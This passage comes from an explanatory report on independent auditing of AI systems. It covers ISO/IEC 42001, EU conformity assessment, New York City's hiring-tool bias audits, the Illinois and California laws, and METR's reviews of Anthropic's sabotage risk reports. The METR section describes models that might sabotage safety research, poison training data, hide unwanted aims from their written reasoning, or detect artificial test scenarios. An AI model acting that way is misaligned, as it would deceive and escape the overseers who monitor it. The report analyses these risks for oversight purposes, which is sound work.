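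| Review of a risk argument | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | METR's reviews of Anthropic | An outsider found the vendor's reasoning sound |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. A certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what it has written down. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

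The organisation decides which departments and products the certificate covers. It may also leave out controls on the standard's list if it gives a reason. The note-writing vendor could earn a certificate by holding a hazard review every quarter, even if nobody at those reviews mentioned interpreters.

One of the EU AI Act's two routes for conformity assessment is self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The provider checks its own quality management, documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. Most of the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, take this route, so no outsider has to check these systems before sale.

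The other route uses a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for more tests, and issues a certificate if the system passes. Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition need a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards. AI in medical devices goes through the assessment that EU device law already requires, which often involves a notified body. Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, so a notified body can ask why a provider's list omits one, but only if it has thought of that risk.

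Some schemes combine checks. Under UN Regulation No. 185, for example, a manufacturer of driverless cars needs both an audited safety management system and a safety case that an authority has reviewed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has written the most detailed public reviews of an AI company's risk argument. The reviews concern *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer.

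METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests and answers to follow-up questions. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

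The checklist led Anthropic to correct its report. The company first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, people who read that reasoning are less likely to catch a bad motive. Nobody had checked closely enough before METR asked, but as far as anyone can tell, Anthropic had not hidden the fact from METR.

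METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might act on unwanted aims without writing them down, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. It also thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed, and that the report did not explain how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

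METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It sent the company a first draft after two weeks. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections.

METR was concerned that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. It knew of misbehaviour the tests had missed, and it expected the model to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial. It was also concerned about the evidence that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Three first answered that the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two that it already could. All five changed their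 answers after the company followed up with them, and the company reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this within three months. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR worried that it had also put pressure on the five employees.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, though these counts are only a rough measure of improvement. METR downgraded one concern, about whether training rewarded power-seeking, because of information Anthropic shared privately, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that the answer was good enough. Readers may also have seen an outdated report, because METR (2026) published its review while still expecting Anthropic to update the public text to match the version it had assessed. METR (2026) did the same in May with a review of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

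METR also rated the step from "each listed pathway to sabotage is unlikely" to "sabotage is unlikely", which corresponds to claim 1 in the note-writing vendor's safety case. It marked this step as sufficient in both reviews but did not explain how it had checked. The first report listed nine pathways and the second listed eight, because Anthropic had dropped leaks that sabotage the developer. That pathway may not matter much, but readers can't judge this from the reviews.

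### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

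In the law's first autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the documents as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites of 391 employers, drawn largely from those that hire Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

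The rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which depends on how much weight the employer gives to the output. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

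Employers may also hold back bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market would fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, so a lawyer might well advise it to risk the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day instead.

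In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them, so employers did publish some unfavourable results. A more basic problem was that 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 20 applicants in the example above had left the question about sex blank, and all were women. The women's ratio would be 0.67 if none of the 20 had advanced and 1.0 if all of them had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, and that 28% would be below 0.8 if the missing applicants resembled the others.

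Some audits measured almost nothing. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little hiring data of its own, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains no data from its own hiring. One vendor nevertheless announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias.

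The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

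The 17 potential problems are not proven violations, and 32 companies are too few to show how common violations are. But two sets of officials reached very different results from the same documents, so it matters who checks the auditors and how.

### Illinois's annual audits and California's verification law

Illinois will require audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. The Act covers much the same companies as New York's law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act largely follows the California and New York laws but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit.

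A developer must commission its first audit by 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, and then one every year. The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these conditions:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
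| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result |
| Access | The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require work on its premises |
| Report | The auditor states whether the developer substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls |
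| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |

The audit covers whether a developer complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which developers must publish and follow, as in California and New York. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised before a release and that the responsible executive approved the results. The section does not require the auditor to run new tests or decide whether the company promised enough. A company could in principle comply fully with a framework as weak as the median one in SaferAI's assessment, which scored 18%.

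The choice of auditor caused the most argument in the legislature. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that an early critic complained the bill would not stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who may audit, partly at the suggestion of Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

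California has so far chosen a looser arrangement in its law SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then have the power to verify what the companies tell them. The aim is partly to gather evidence for later laws, since rules written too early may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed.

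That bargain depends on someone being able to do the verifying. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The pool of experts is small, judging by the report's list of contributors. Since finishing work on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

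California has begun to establish AI auditing as a profession. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations and includes requirements on their expertise. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. A registry would address the problem of unqualified people presenting themselves as auditors, but it would not supply the technical standards that TechNet found missing.

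### Cotra's argument that auditing is premature

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies have yet said much that an auditor could check. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and the argument concerns only the risk that people lose control of AI.

An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and a settled way of testing it. Cotra thinks both are missing. Companies' claims about loss of control are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor today might certify that a company had done what it said without anyone knowing whether that was enough.

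Cotra would therefore have outsiders focus on producing evidence. Investigators would pick an important question, such as whether a company's monitoring catches a model that hides its actions, test it in several ways and publish as much of the data as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could draw their own conclusions. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. METR's own investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

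Supporters of audits can reply that auditors can already check much of a company's work, including facts such as whether a monitoring system was switched on in March, what share of sessions it covered and who approved a release. METR, for instance, learned that Anthropic monitored about 10% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and recommended raising the figure to nearly 100%. The law firm Cooley (2026) similarly describes the Illinois Act as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that the processes operate as intended.

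They can also argue that audits create demand for clearer claims, and the March review gives this some support. METR had complained that Anthropic did not specify which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, and wanted them stated, ideally, in a form that a test could refute. Anthropic revised the report and METR withdrew the complaint, but the final review still found too few predictions that could turn out wrong.

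New York's experience raises problems for both sides. The impact ratio is a standard number that is easy to check, yet the audits revealed little about discrimination because data were missing, samples were unsuitable and employers could opt out. A good audit therefore needs more than precise claims. Starting early also carries the risk that customers will mistake a narrow pass for a broad one, as the vendor that advertised its audit as proof of no bias illustrates. For now, the case for auditing is much stronger for questions of fact about a company's conduct than for the question of whether its models might escape control. A law could require audits of company conduct and fund research on loss of control, and Cotra, who regards auditing as a valuable aim, might not object.

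### Scope, access, time and money

Whoever defines the scope of an audit largely decides what it can find. New York only requires auditors to compare candidates by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over fifty, or everyone who used a screen reader, could still get perfect ratios. The American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk or protect companies more than people.

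Limited access constrains even independent reviewers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train its models. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from published documents. An auditor in Illinois will see far more, but will find it hard to compare a company's statements from one year to the next if barred from taking notes or copying files.

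Outside reviews can also take too long. The DeepMind review took so long that the safety case had expired by the time the review appeared. METR worked much faster on Opus 4.6, but the model had already been in public use for weeks when METR finished. METR counted those weeks without a major incident as evidence, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. This is sensible reasoning about the model, but it could not have informed the decision to release it. Annual audits have a similar problem when a developer releases several models a year.

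The auditor's income is harder to deal with. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution rules that found false or fabricated data from both companies and the third-party auditors who checked them. A state could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on developers.

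Companies can also influence what reviewers publish. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review. It didn't, and the only change was to the wording of one minor issue, because the original wording revealed too much about how the company trains its models. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. As long as a veto exists, the public cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

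Even with more money, time and access, an auditor who works only from the company's list can miss hazards that the company left out. An auditor could confirm every entry in the note-writing vendor's log and never consider the interpreters. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to look for hazards independently, preferably before reading the log. The hospital could ask for a week of consultations with its own interpreters and patients, then compare the auditor's findings with the vendor's entries. If the auditor found six serious hazards and the log contained only three of them, the hospital would have good reason to think others were missing too. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Illinois Act requires an auditor to do this.
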